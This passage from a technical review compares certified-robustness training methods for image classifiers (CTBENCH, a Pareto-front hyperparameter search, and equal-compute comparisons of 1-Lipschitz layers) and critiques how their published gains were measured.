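The losses are most consistent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This table shows the change from the literature result to *CTBENCH*, in percentage points:

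| Method | Natural | Certified | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | +0.65 | +3.14 | +3.79 |
| CROWN-IBP | −3.92 | +3.14 | −0.78 |
| SABR | −1.38 | +0.77 | −0.61 |
| TAPS | −0.65 | −0.29 | −0.94 |
| STAPS | −2.71 | +1.23 | −1.48 |
| MTL-IBP | −1.29 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

IBP and CROWN-IBP gained the same amount of certified accuracy, but IBP also gained natural accuracy, while CROWN-IBP lost almost four points of it. De Palma and colleagues had tuned MTL-IBP for the sum of the two accuracies. By that sum, *CTBENCH* improved only IBP at this radius, and the published networks of the other five methods are slightly better.

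Some of the new records may reflect a different trade-off between natural and certified accuracy more than better training. Mao and colleagues show how easily this trade-off shifts when they vary λ for SABR and STAPS and α for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Reducing the influence of the interval bounds raises both accuracies at first, but beyond a certain point certified accuracy falls steeply while natural accuracy keeps rising. Developers can choose any setting past that point, so two developers with different goals will report different numbers for the same method.

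The pattern is different on TinyImageNet, where every method except MTL-IBP improved on both accuracies. The published settings there were simply not very good.

### Better code or better settings

The gains could come from the new library or from the tuning. Mao and colleagues measured both effects in only one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3. There, the new library added 0.08 points, less than the usual variation between seeds, and the tuning added the other 0.62.

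They consider a full separation "doomed to fail", partly because the older code cannot run settings with w below 1 and partly because a single run would probably not reproduce published results that are the best of three seeds.

A useful test is still possible despite these obstacles. In 23 of the 30 settings that *CTBENCH* chose, w is 1 anyway, and averaging several runs would account for differences between seeds. The test would run the old and the new code, each with the old and the new settings. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the only missing combination is the old code with the new settings. A result near 93.80% would mean that tuning alone explains the gain, while a much lower one would mean that the new settings work only with the new code.

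Two further experiments give partial evidence. In one, the team trained IBP with different L1 coefficients. The table compares no penalty with the best nonzero coefficient they list. The last column repeats how far apart two single runs must be for their difference to be significant at the 5% level, as estimated from the three-seed experiments.

| Dataset and radius | No penalty | Best with penalty | Change | Change needed |
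| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.21 | 98.26 | +0.05 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.56 | 93.82 | +0.26 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.45 | 55.99 | +0.54 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 | 34.36 | −0.92 | 1.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.04 | 19.82 | +0.78 | 0.80 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that a tuned L1 penalty helps in most cases, especially at small radii. None of the changes is large enough to establish this. Four are positive, but each is the best result from three coefficients, and choosing the best of three favours a positive result even if the penalty does nothing. It is clearer that too large a penalty does harm at 2/255.

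The penalty can't explain most of IBP's improvement on the photograph benchmarks. Without it, IBP still scores 2.60 points above its published result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1.17 points above on TinyImageNet.

The other experiment compares *CTBENCH* with De Palma's code on the five-layer CNN5, probably on MNIST at 0.3. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 9.64 points higher than IBP's with De Palma's code, but 0.39 points lower with *CTBENCH*. Whether MTL-IBP appears to be a large advance or none at all therefore depends on which library is used.

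The settings may have differed as well as the code. IBP's natural accuracy is 93.16% with De Palma's code and 98.19% in *CTBENCH*, which suggests that something went badly wrong in the first run. MTL-IBP's natural accuracy is nearly the same in both, at 98.39% and 98.41%. A newer method's own codebase may well be a poor choice for running the baselines it is compared with.

### Limits of the common tuning

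The results of tuning with a hand-designed grid depend on which values the grid includes. On TinyImageNet, the chosen MTL-IBP setting has the lowest allowed w, the highest allowed α and the highest listed L1 coefficient, so a better setting may lie outside the range. The search also chose the lowest w on other benchmarks. It chose a value below 1 seven times, and six of those times the value was 0.7, the minimum. At 8/255, the best L1 coefficient was 0 for all six certified training methods, but the published list of values does not include 0, so it is not a complete record of the search.

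The search was also less thorough for some settings than for others. For SABR's box size, Mao and colleagues usually kept the published value and otherwise tried only larger ones. Smaller boxes weaken the influence of the interval bounds, which often helps at small radii. Not trying them may be one reason SABR scored so much lower on TinyImageNet than in the later search by Kaulen and colleagues, although that search also changed many other settings.

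The comparison also reports only one configuration of each method per benchmark, tuned for one goal. Kaulen and colleagues argue that reporting a single configuration can mislead readers about a method's overall performance, because there is a trade-off between natural and certified accuracy.

*CTBENCH* covers only deterministic ℓ∞ certificates. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons in randomized smoothing are just as uneven, because papers use different networks, training procedures, hyperparameters and noise distributions. They recommend building a similar library for smoothing but did not test whether one would change the published rankings.

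## Comparing whole accuracy trade-offs instead of single settings

Mao and colleagues reported one network per method on each benchmark, chosen for its certified accuracy. But each method can produce a range of networks, some with higher natural accuracy and some with higher certified accuracy, and the choice among them can determine which method looks better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's best trade-offs between the two accuracies and compared the ones they found.

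The two published MTL-IBP results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show the problem. The original network has 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy, and the one in *CTBENCH* has 78.82% and 64.41%. The original classifies 129 more unperturbed test images correctly, but the *CTBENCH* network certifies 117 more, so neither is better on both measures. The *CTBENCH* network suits anyone who would give up more than 1.1 correctly classified images to certify one more.

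### Dominance

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates.

Neither of the two MTL-IBP results dominates the other. Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy. It dominates the original MTL-IBP result but not the later one, which has lower natural accuracy but certifies 0.30 points more. Whether SABR looks clearly better therefore depends on which MTL-IBP result is used for the comparison. Another SABR network from the same search, with 80.15% natural and 64.44% certified accuracy, dominates both, although its margins are as small as 0.04 points of natural accuracy over the original result and 0.03 points of certified accuracy over the later one.

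Adding natural and certified accuracy gives a single winner, but it requires fixing how much each accuracy is worth. Weighted sums can also miss useful networks. Suppose a third MTL-IBP network had 79.4% natural and 63.75% certified accuracy. Neither published network would dominate it, but it would lie just below the straight line between them, so every weighted sum would rank at least one of them above it.

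### Hypervolume

Hypervolume turns a whole front into one number. With two accuracies it is an area: the part of the plane that the front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. For the two MTL-IBP results and a reference point at zero, it is

0.8011 × 0.6324 + 0.7882 × (0.6441 − 0.6324) = 0.5066 + 0.0092 ≈ 0.516

The first product is the rectangle below the original network. The second is the strip that the later network adds on top.

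Adding the SABR network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy raises the hypervolume by 2.3%, to 0.528. With a reference point at 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy, the same network raises it by 9.3%, from 0.0489 to 0.0535. Percentage gains in hypervolume therefore mean little without the reference point. Hypervolume also doesn't distinguish a front that is strong at high natural accuracy from one that is strong at high certified accuracy, so it is better suited to guiding a search than to choosing a method.

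### How the search works

Kaulen and colleagues searched over 12 parameters for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP, and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP:

| Parameter | Methods | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | all | 0 to 5 epochs |
| Ramp-up | all | 10 epochs to 75% of the run |
| Training radius, relative to test radius | all | 1 to 2 |
| Optimiser | all | Adam, AdamW or RAdam |
| Learning rate | all | 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 |
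| Size and timing of two learning-rate drops | all | three parameters |
| L1 coefficient | all | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight of Shi's temporary penalties | all | 0 to 1 |
| κ at start and end | IBP, CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| β at end | CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| Relative box size λ | SABR | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Weight α on the IBP loss | MTL-IBP | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Attack steps | SABR, MTL-IBP | 1 to 10 |
| Attack step size | SABR, MTL-IBP | 0.1 to 2 |
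| Scaling of the attack radius | SABR, MTL-IBP | 1 to 3 |

A grid over this many parameters would need too many training runs, so the team used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next setting. It starts with ten random settings. For each one, the program trains a network, measures its natural accuracy and estimates its certified accuracy with incomplete verifiers. It runs IBP first, then CROWN-IBP and CROWN on the images still undecided.

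The program then fits Gaussian processes to the results. These statistical models predict the score of an untried setting from the scores of similar ones and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. To pick the next setting, the program calculates each candidate's expected hypervolume improvement, which is the area the candidate would add to the current front, averaged over the scores that are possible under the models.

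Suppose the current front consists of the two published MTL-IBP results. One candidate has an even chance of reaching 81.96% and 64.11%, which would add 0.012, or 79% and 63%, which would add nothing, so its expected improvement is 0.006. Another candidate is certain to reach 79.5% and 64.0%, but this adds only 0.00005 because it covers little new area between the existing points. The search therefore tries the first candidate, which is riskier but has the higher expected improvement.

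Constraints keep the search away from networks too inaccurate to be useful. At 2/255, a setting counts only if it reaches 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy. The corresponding minimums are 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on TinyImageNet.

The team ran three searches of 100 trials each, with different seeds, for every method and benchmark. When a front had more than five settings, they grouped those with nearly identical scores and kept one at random from each group. The grouping distance is 0.05, which must mean percentage points, because a distance of 5 points would merge almost the whole front. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks with the usual limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and built the final fronts from those results.

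### Do the fast verifiers pick the right settings?

The search never runs α,β-CROWN on a setting that the incomplete verifiers rate poorly, so its result depends on how they rank the settings. Kaulen and colleagues checked this ranking on the networks they verified with both incomplete verifiers and α,β-CROWN. The table gives the rank correlation between the two certified accuracies, with the number of networks in brackets. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

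| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76. At 8/255 the fast verifiers rank settings almost perfectly. At 2/255 they are a poor guide for MTL-IBP, since a correlation of 0.33 among ten networks could easily be chance. The perfect correlation for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet comes from only two networks, so it could only have been 1 or −1.

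The fast verifiers can also put the methods in the wrong order. At 2/255, the hypervolume during the search was 0.482 for MTL-IBP and 0.475 for SABR. Complete verification reverses this order, with the published points giving about 0.527 for MTL-IBP and 0.535 for SABR.

All these networks had already passed the selection, so the correlations don't measure how many good settings the fast verifiers rejected. The 40% minimum at 2/255 increases the risk of such rejections. When the team retrained the published SABR setting, the fast verifiers certified only 46.29%, although the published result with complete verification is 62.84%. A setting that relied a little more on branch and bound might have fallen below the minimum.

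Kaulen's team considers a full check infeasible, but checking a sample would still be informative. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, they could verify ten MTL-IBP networks on all test images in 208 hours. At that rate, checking 20 discarded settings on 1,000 images each would take about 42 hours, or somewhat longer if those networks are harder to verify.

### What the fronts show

The table compares each method's single *CTBENCH* result with the two ends of its front. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

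| Benchmark | Method | Single result | Front, highest natural | Front, highest certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
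| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

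On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved most. Its certified accuracy was 53.97% in the literature and 57.11% in *CTBENCH*, and is now 60.94%. Another network on its front has the same certified accuracy as the *CTBENCH* network, but a natural accuracy of 77.69% instead of 67.60%. Better tuning explains only part of the improvement over *CTBENCH*, which used loss fusion, while Kaulen's team ran CROWN-IBP without it on CIFAR-10.

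The improvement halves the gap between CROWN-IBP and the best certified accuracy, from 7.30 to 3.67 points, but CROWN-IBP still clearly trails. At a natural accuracy of about 79.5%, it certifies 54.13% of images, while a SABR network with slightly higher natural accuracy certifies 64.49%. IBP is further behind, with certified accuracy 8.62 points below MTL-IBP's, about the same gap as before.

Only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is best for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At this radius, the claim about SABR is better supported. A SABR network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy beats the network at the high-natural-accuracy end of MTL-IBP's front by 0.42 points in natural accuracy and 1.29 points in certified accuracy. The certified gap is just under the 1.30 points needed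 to separate single runs. At the other end, MTL-IBP leads by 0.12 points, which is too little to distinguish from variation between seeds.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the four methods' highest certified accuracies lie within 0.96 points of each other, and all four methods contribute to the combined front. The older methods had been underestimated here too, mainly in natural accuracy. One CROWN-IBP network reaches 55.11% natural and 33.77% certified accuracy, which is 6.86 and 1.18 points above the *CTBENCH* result for CROWN-IBP.

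The fronts help explain a gap in natural accuracy that *CTBENCH* left open. In that benchmark, MTL-IBP had almost the same certified accuracy as IBP but 5.77 points more natural accuracy. On the new fronts, IBP reaches 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy, and a comparable MTL-IBP network reaches 54.18% and 35.27%. So tuning IBP with natural accuracy in mind removes a little under half of MTL-IBP's lead.

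On TinyImageNet, SABR, a newer method, improved the most. Its certified accuracy rose by 7.90 points and its natural accuracy by 10.03. De Palma and colleagues had already retuned SABR on this dataset for *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* and found that it came close to MTL-IBP, an earlier sign that the published settings were poor.

MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 30.67%, but SABR has higher natural accuracy than MTL-IBP. IBP gained about 2 points of certified accuracy and 5 of natural accuracy, while CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy barely changed. The best newer method now leads the best older one by 8.47 points of certified accuracy, up from 5.59 in *CTBENCH*.

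Kaulen and colleagues write in their public summary that earlier evaluations underestimated older methods in particular, and in their abstract that past advances were less pronounced than assumed. These claims fit the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, but not for TinyImageNet, where better tuning increased the newer methods' lead. They match the results more closely in the paper's conclusion, where they write that progress has been small at the large radius and larger than assumed at the small ones.

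### Which parameters move a network along the front

Each newer method has one main parameter. In MTL-IBP, α = 0 gives pure adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP. SABR's λ covers the same range. De Palma and colleagues call losses that cover this range expressive, and argue that covering it matters more than the exact formula of the loss.

Natural accuracy on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images fell steadily as α grew, while certified accuracy under a complete verifier could rise first and then fall. MTL-IBP's best trade-offs came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255.

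Kaulen and colleagues also found that α and λ were highly important on every benchmark. On MTL-IBP's front at 8/255, α is 0.216 at the end with high natural accuracy, and about 0.5 in the middle and at the end with high certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP have neither parameter, and κ controls much of their trade-off between natural and certified accuracy.

But the main control doesn't determine the result alone, as three SABR networks for 2/255 show:

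| Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | λ | Training radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 83.10 | 60.03 | 0.012 | 2.3/255 |
| 81.96 | 64.11 | 0.012 | 3.1/255 |
| 79.90 | 64.49 | 0.029 | 3.1/255 |

The first two have the same λ, but their certified accuracies differ by 4.08 points. The larger training radius is one likely reason, but the table can't isolate its effect because the learning rates and L1 coefficients also differ. For IBP, a larger training radius also went with higher certified accuracy at 8/255, and the network at the end with high certified accuracy trained at 11.7/255.

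Much of what went wrong with SABR on TinyImageNet came from the choice of λ. *CTBENCH* used 0.4, while the new search selected 0.001 or 0.002. At those values, SABR is almost the same as adversarial training, with only a tiny box around the attack point. The search also selected up to eight attack steps, while *CTBENCH* used one.

The optimiser also changed. Earlier papers all used Adam, but of the 17 SABR and MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen's team lists for the three benchmarks, 13 use RAdam and four use AdamW. Some of the gain over older results may therefore come from ordinary improvements to neural-network training that are not specific to certified training.

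### Where the search space ends

A front contains the best settings that one search found, so it can depend on the ranges searched. Kaulen's team intended the ranges to include every value from the literature, but their upper limit for SABR's λ is 0.5, and *CTBENCH* used 0.7 at 8/255. At that radius, their SABR network with the highest certified accuracy uses λ = 0.5, and its certified accuracy is 0.38 points lower than that of the *CTBENCH* network. That difference is within the usual variation between seeds, but a wider range might have extended SABR's front.

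On TinyImageNet, the search instead reached the lower limits of its ranges. Both listed MTL-IBP settings have α = 0.001, and two of the three SABR settings have λ = 0.001, so smaller values might do better.

At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP give the best certificates when natural accuracy is high, and only these two exceed 60% natural accuracy. They are also the only methods that could use κ to put weight on the ordinary loss. MTL-IBP could have done the same with an attack radius of zero, because the attack point would then be the original image and the MTL-IBP loss would become the IBP loss with a constant κ = 1 − α. But the search never let the attack radius fall below the training radius. IBP's advantage at high natural accuracy may therefore come more from the search space than from the method.

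Later networks also show that the fronts are not final. Kaulen supplied a standard CNN7 at 2/255 for the 2026 verification competition. It has 83.54% natural and 66.04% certified accuracy, and it dominates every network in the table above for that benchmark. The earlier search had therefore not found the best results MTL-IBP can achieve on this architecture, whatever changed in the training.

### Varying α alone

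A much simpler way to draw a front is to take a published setting and vary only its main parameter. Kaulen et al. tried this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, training networks with 20 values of α between 10⁻⁶ and 1 while keeping De Palma et al.'s other parameters fixed. They compared certified accuracies using CROWN. The full search did about as well as this sweep at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and could do better at 2/255.

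The baseline did well, given that it used 20 training runs and the search used 300. But it depends on earlier manual tuning by experts, which the search doesn't need, so it would not be available for a new method with no good published setting.

The comparison also favours the search in two ways. First, the search used CROWN as one of its incomplete verifiers for scoring, whereas De Palma and colleagues tuned their setting for a complete verifier. Second, the 20 values cover six orders of magnitude, so only about three fall between 0.001 and 0.01, where De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs at 2/255. Testing more closely spaced values in that range, followed by complete verification, would be a harder test for the full search.

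The team also ran the search for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, another relative of MTL-IBP that multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them. At 2/255, CC-IBP did better at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, with Exp-IBP slightly behind. At 8/255, MTL-IBP dominated both by a small margin. These results also rely on incomplete verification, so they are least reliable at 2/255, where the choice of verifier matters most.

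### The library and the released networks

The search is part of RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, a library that implements nine certified training methods, including all six in *CTBENCH*. Using one library for all methods removes many differences in code, but a better library could still make every new result look better than published ones. The team reran published settings and mostly got scores slightly below the published ones, which is evidence against this.

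These reruns are a sound test for IBP and MTL-IBP but a weaker one for SABR and CROWN-IBP. The published SABR result at 2/255 used a complete verifier, while the rerun used CROWN. CROWN certified 46.29%, and attacks showed that the rerun's certified accuracy could be at most 64.06%, so a complete verifier could have given a result far below the published 62.84% or slightly above it. The published CROWN-IBP network had a different architecture and a longer training schedule. Its certified accuracy of 53.97% matches the rerun exactly, but its natural accuracy is 4.26 points higher, so the match is partly a coincidence.

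Luck in the single training runs remains a weakness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 networks from the final fronts, including those for MNIST and for other architectures, with the reported accuracies of each. Without training anything, others can check these accuracies, run a newer verifier on the networks, or compare two networks image by image, but they can't tell how much luck affected the accuracies.

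Users who run the search themselves need to check which images they tune on. The MNIST tutorial for CTRAIN passes the test images to the search as validation data and then evaluates the chosen network on the same images. The tutorial is a quick demonstration with three trials, but a user who copies it for a real experiment would be tuning on the test set. The example on the library's main page holds out validation images, unlike the main experiments in the paper.

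### What the search costs

The table gives the hours for each method's search and for the complete verification of the selected networks. Each job used one H100 GPU.

| Method | 2/255: search | 2/255: verification | 8/255: search | 8/255: verification | TinyImageNet: search | TinyImageNet: verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 96 | 226 | 159 | 494 | 758 | 408 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 752 | 457 | 202 | 1,568 | 210 |
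| SABR | 227 | 1,585 | 297 | 518 | 1,495 | 888 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 1,311 | 340 | 391 | 1,577 | 208 |

The total is about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single GPU, split almost equally between search and verification. Shorter time limits would remove much of the verification time. Kaulen and colleagues advise shortening the limits before reducing the number of trials, because running fewer trials harms the fronts more.

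They found that 50 trials per seed usually give a good approximation, but SABR on TinyImageNet is an exception. Its hypervolume under incomplete verification was 0.1030 after 50 trials per seed and 0.1124 after 100, while MTL-IBP's rose only from 0.1125 to 0.1136. If the search had stopped at 50 trials per seed, MTL-IBP would have appeared 9% ahead instead of 1%. Equal budgets can therefore still favour the method whose good settings are easier to find. SABR's front was still improving when the search ended, gaining 2% over the last 25 trials per seed.

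## Compute, network size and extra data in Lipschitz comparisons

A single run of a Lipschitz-bounded network gives both its answer and a certificate, so its certified accuracy does not depend on how long a verifier searches, unlike that of the networks Kaulen and colleagues compared. But published comparisons of Lipschitz-bounded networks include models that differ more than a hundredfold in size, and some of the models were trained on millions of extra images. The new layer that a paper introduces may therefore contribute little to a higher score.

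### A certificate from the two highest scores

A 1-Lipschitz network is the case L = 1 of a more general condition. A network f has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2 if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Suppose the input moves by a distance r. The changes in the class scores then have squares that sum to at most (Lr)². The gap between the two highest scores shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which can be at most Lr/√2 each. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · Lr, and the answer cannot change within

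r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the radius is 0.4/√2 = 0.283, just over 72/255.

To find L, developers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The product can be much higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink every vector tenfold. The certified radius is therefore ten times smaller than it could be. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because they preserve all lengths. Orthogonality is hard to enforce in convolutions without heavy computation, and researchers have proposed many exact and approximate methods.

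The certificate is guaranteed only if L is at least the true Lipschitz constant. If a developer assumes L = 1 and the true constant is 1.1, a certificate for 36/255 holds only up to 32.7/255. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method. The code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius for an even larger share. The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports that the released code for another method, ECO, did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in the paper's tests. The appendix also gives a check that takes little compute, based on the fact that the variance of a batch's activations can never grow from one 1-Lipschitz layer to the next.

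### Seven layers with equal training time

Meunier and colleagues, who introduced the CPL layer, wrote that they could not test it on the same architectures as its competitors because the layers were too different. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, however, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) put seven layer constructions into one convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimiser. They also listed how many epochs each could complete in two hours on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 25 million parameters.

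| Layer | How it limits the Lipschitz constant to 1 | Epochs in two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCOP | builds an orthogonal filter from small orthogonal pieces | 94 |
| Cayley | turns a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, separately for each image frequency | 70 |
| SOC | takes the exponential of a convolution with the same symmetry, using a truncated series | 201 |
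| AOL | rescales the weights so that no vector can grow | 367 |
| LOT | turns a matrix V into V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), separately for each image frequency | 11 |
| CPL | subtracts 2Wᵀσ(Wx + b)/‖W‖² from its input x, where σ is usually a ReLU | 522 |
| SLL | works like CPL but uses AOL's rescaling | 353 |

Prach and colleagues fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU and let the number of epochs vary. They argue that all the layers they compared could reach similar accuracy if trained to convergence, but that the loss falls too slowly to get there in practice. They tested four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each, they tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay and chose the best on held-out training images, which avoids tuning on the test set.

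The next table compares the published results, as the appendix lists them, with the best result for each layer at any network size. Unless stated otherwise, certified accuracies in this section are percentages for CIFAR-10 at the conventional ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Layer | Published | Parameters of published network | Equal time, 2 hours | Equal time, 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCOP | 58.2 | 2 million | 57.9 | 61.5 |
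| Cayley | 59.1 | 2 million | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| SOC | 61.9 | 24 million | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| AOL | 64.0 | 136 million | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| LOT | 64.4 | 27 million | 59.6 | 64.6 |
| CPL | 64.4 | 236 million | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| SLL | 65.8 | 236 million | 59.8 | 62.8 |

SLL drops from first place to fourth, and its lead over BCOP shrinks from the published 7.6 points to 1.3. SOC rises from fifth to first. A later SOC network with better training techniques had already reached 67.0% with 21 million parameters.

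Part of SLL's drop may come from the loss. Prach and colleagues used a target margin of about 0.4, chosen for a radius of 36/255. The paper that introduced SLL, *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023), used a target margin about five times as large, which suits larger radii.

The ranking also depends on training time. CPL leads SOC by 1.3 points after two hours but trails it by 1.1 after 24. The largest networks do badly in short runs. For example, the largest SLL network certifies 38.9% after two hours and 62.3% after 24. Even after 24 hours, the second-largest size is usually best.

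One weakness is that Prach and colleagues tuned only in two-hour runs and reused those settings for the longer ones. For the LOT network in the table of epochs, they chose a learning rate from 11 epochs of training and then trained for about 130. They also report no repeated runs. In an earlier experiment with small networks of this family, standard deviations over five runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.57 points, so SOC's lead over CPL could be due to chance.

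The order changes again on other datasets. SOC is also best on CIFAR-100, with 34.9%, but LOT is best on TinyImageNet, with 21.9%. On Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and much larger images, CPL is best, with 82.4%. BCOP is second on Imagenette and last on TinyImageNet.

CPL takes only slightly longer per epoch than an ordinary convolution, and SOC takes about three times as long. LOT needs so much memory that its largest network did not fit on an 80 GB GPU. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions, while SOC still applies several convolutions per layer. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when compute is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed matters most.

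They explain the accuracy ranking by how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this by design, AOL and LOT nearly do so at the start of training, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. This explanation fits the results only loosely, since LOT beats SLL on all three datasets with small images and AOL beats SLL on two of them.

### The enlarged BCOP network

The results of an equal-time comparison also depend on how efficiently each layer is implemented. BCOP's original code builds its filters in nested loops. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) rewrote it to run in parallel and extended it to strided convolutions, calling the result AOC. On a ResNet-34 with large batches, training is 103% slower with the original code than with ordinary convolutions, but only 13%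 slower with AOC.

They used this speed to enlarge the original BCOP network from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters. Certified accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.3%, and natural accuracy from 72.2% to 74.0%. The published SLL network of almost the same size, 41 million parameters, has 62.6% certified and 71.2% natural accuracy. The largest SLL network, nearly six times as big as the enlarged BCOP network, has only 1.5 points higher certified accuracy. Enlarging BCOP therefore removed about four fifths of SLL's published lead.

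The new code alone did not make the layer more accurate. On the original small network, AOC's certified accuracy was 58.25%, against 58.26% for BCOP. With a shortcut that saves parameters in strided convolutions, it fell to 49.18%. Boissin and colleagues conclude that any gain must come from larger networks and more training steps.

It is unclear how much of the 6.1-point difference comes from size alone. The large network is deeper as well as wider, and it trained for 3,000 epochs with a newer optimiser, a newer loss and strong image augmentation. In the equal-time experiment, which used the same training recipe throughout, the largest BCOP network scored 3.0 points higher than the smallest, about half of that difference, although it trained for fewer epochs.

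Papers that compared a new layer with the 2019 BCOP network credited the layer with gains that an old layer could also have had. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) made a fairer comparison by putting its own layer and BCOP into the same small network. With five runs each, the Cayley layer scored 59.16% and BCOP scored 58.29%. A larger Cayley network with 21 million parameters later reached 61.4%, so the extra size raised the score more than twice as much as the change of layer did.

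The newer layers still have some advantage. With 24 hours of training, SOC beats BCOP by 4.8 points and CPL beats it by 3.7, a noticeable difference for someone with one GPU. Part of this advantage comes from speed, however, and the AOC code has since made BCOP much faster. Nobody seems to have repeated the equal-time comparison with the faster code.

Parameter counts are an imperfect measure of size too. A BCOP layer with 3 × 3 filters has a third as many parameters as an ordinary convolution with the same number of channels. Matching the counts would make the BCOP network wider and slower than the networks it is compared with.

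### Generated training images

Since about 2023, several of the best results have also relied on extra training images generated by diffusion models. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of this extra data in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. Their images came from a model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so no new photographs were involved. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, so training took the same number of steps with or without the extra data, although the image generator had to be trained first.

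These are the certified accuracies for their largest LOT network:

| Epochs | Real images only | With generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 64.53 | 67.58 |
| 400 | 64.47 | 68.66 |
| 600 | 64.39 | 69.05 |

Longer training did not improve the network on real images alone, but it added 1.47 points when generated images were included. A comparison of layers on CIFAR-10 alone can therefore miss how well a layer would perform with more data and longer training. The extra images helped most where they most reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, so they seem to work by reducing overfitting. The benefit mostly levelled off at about a million images.

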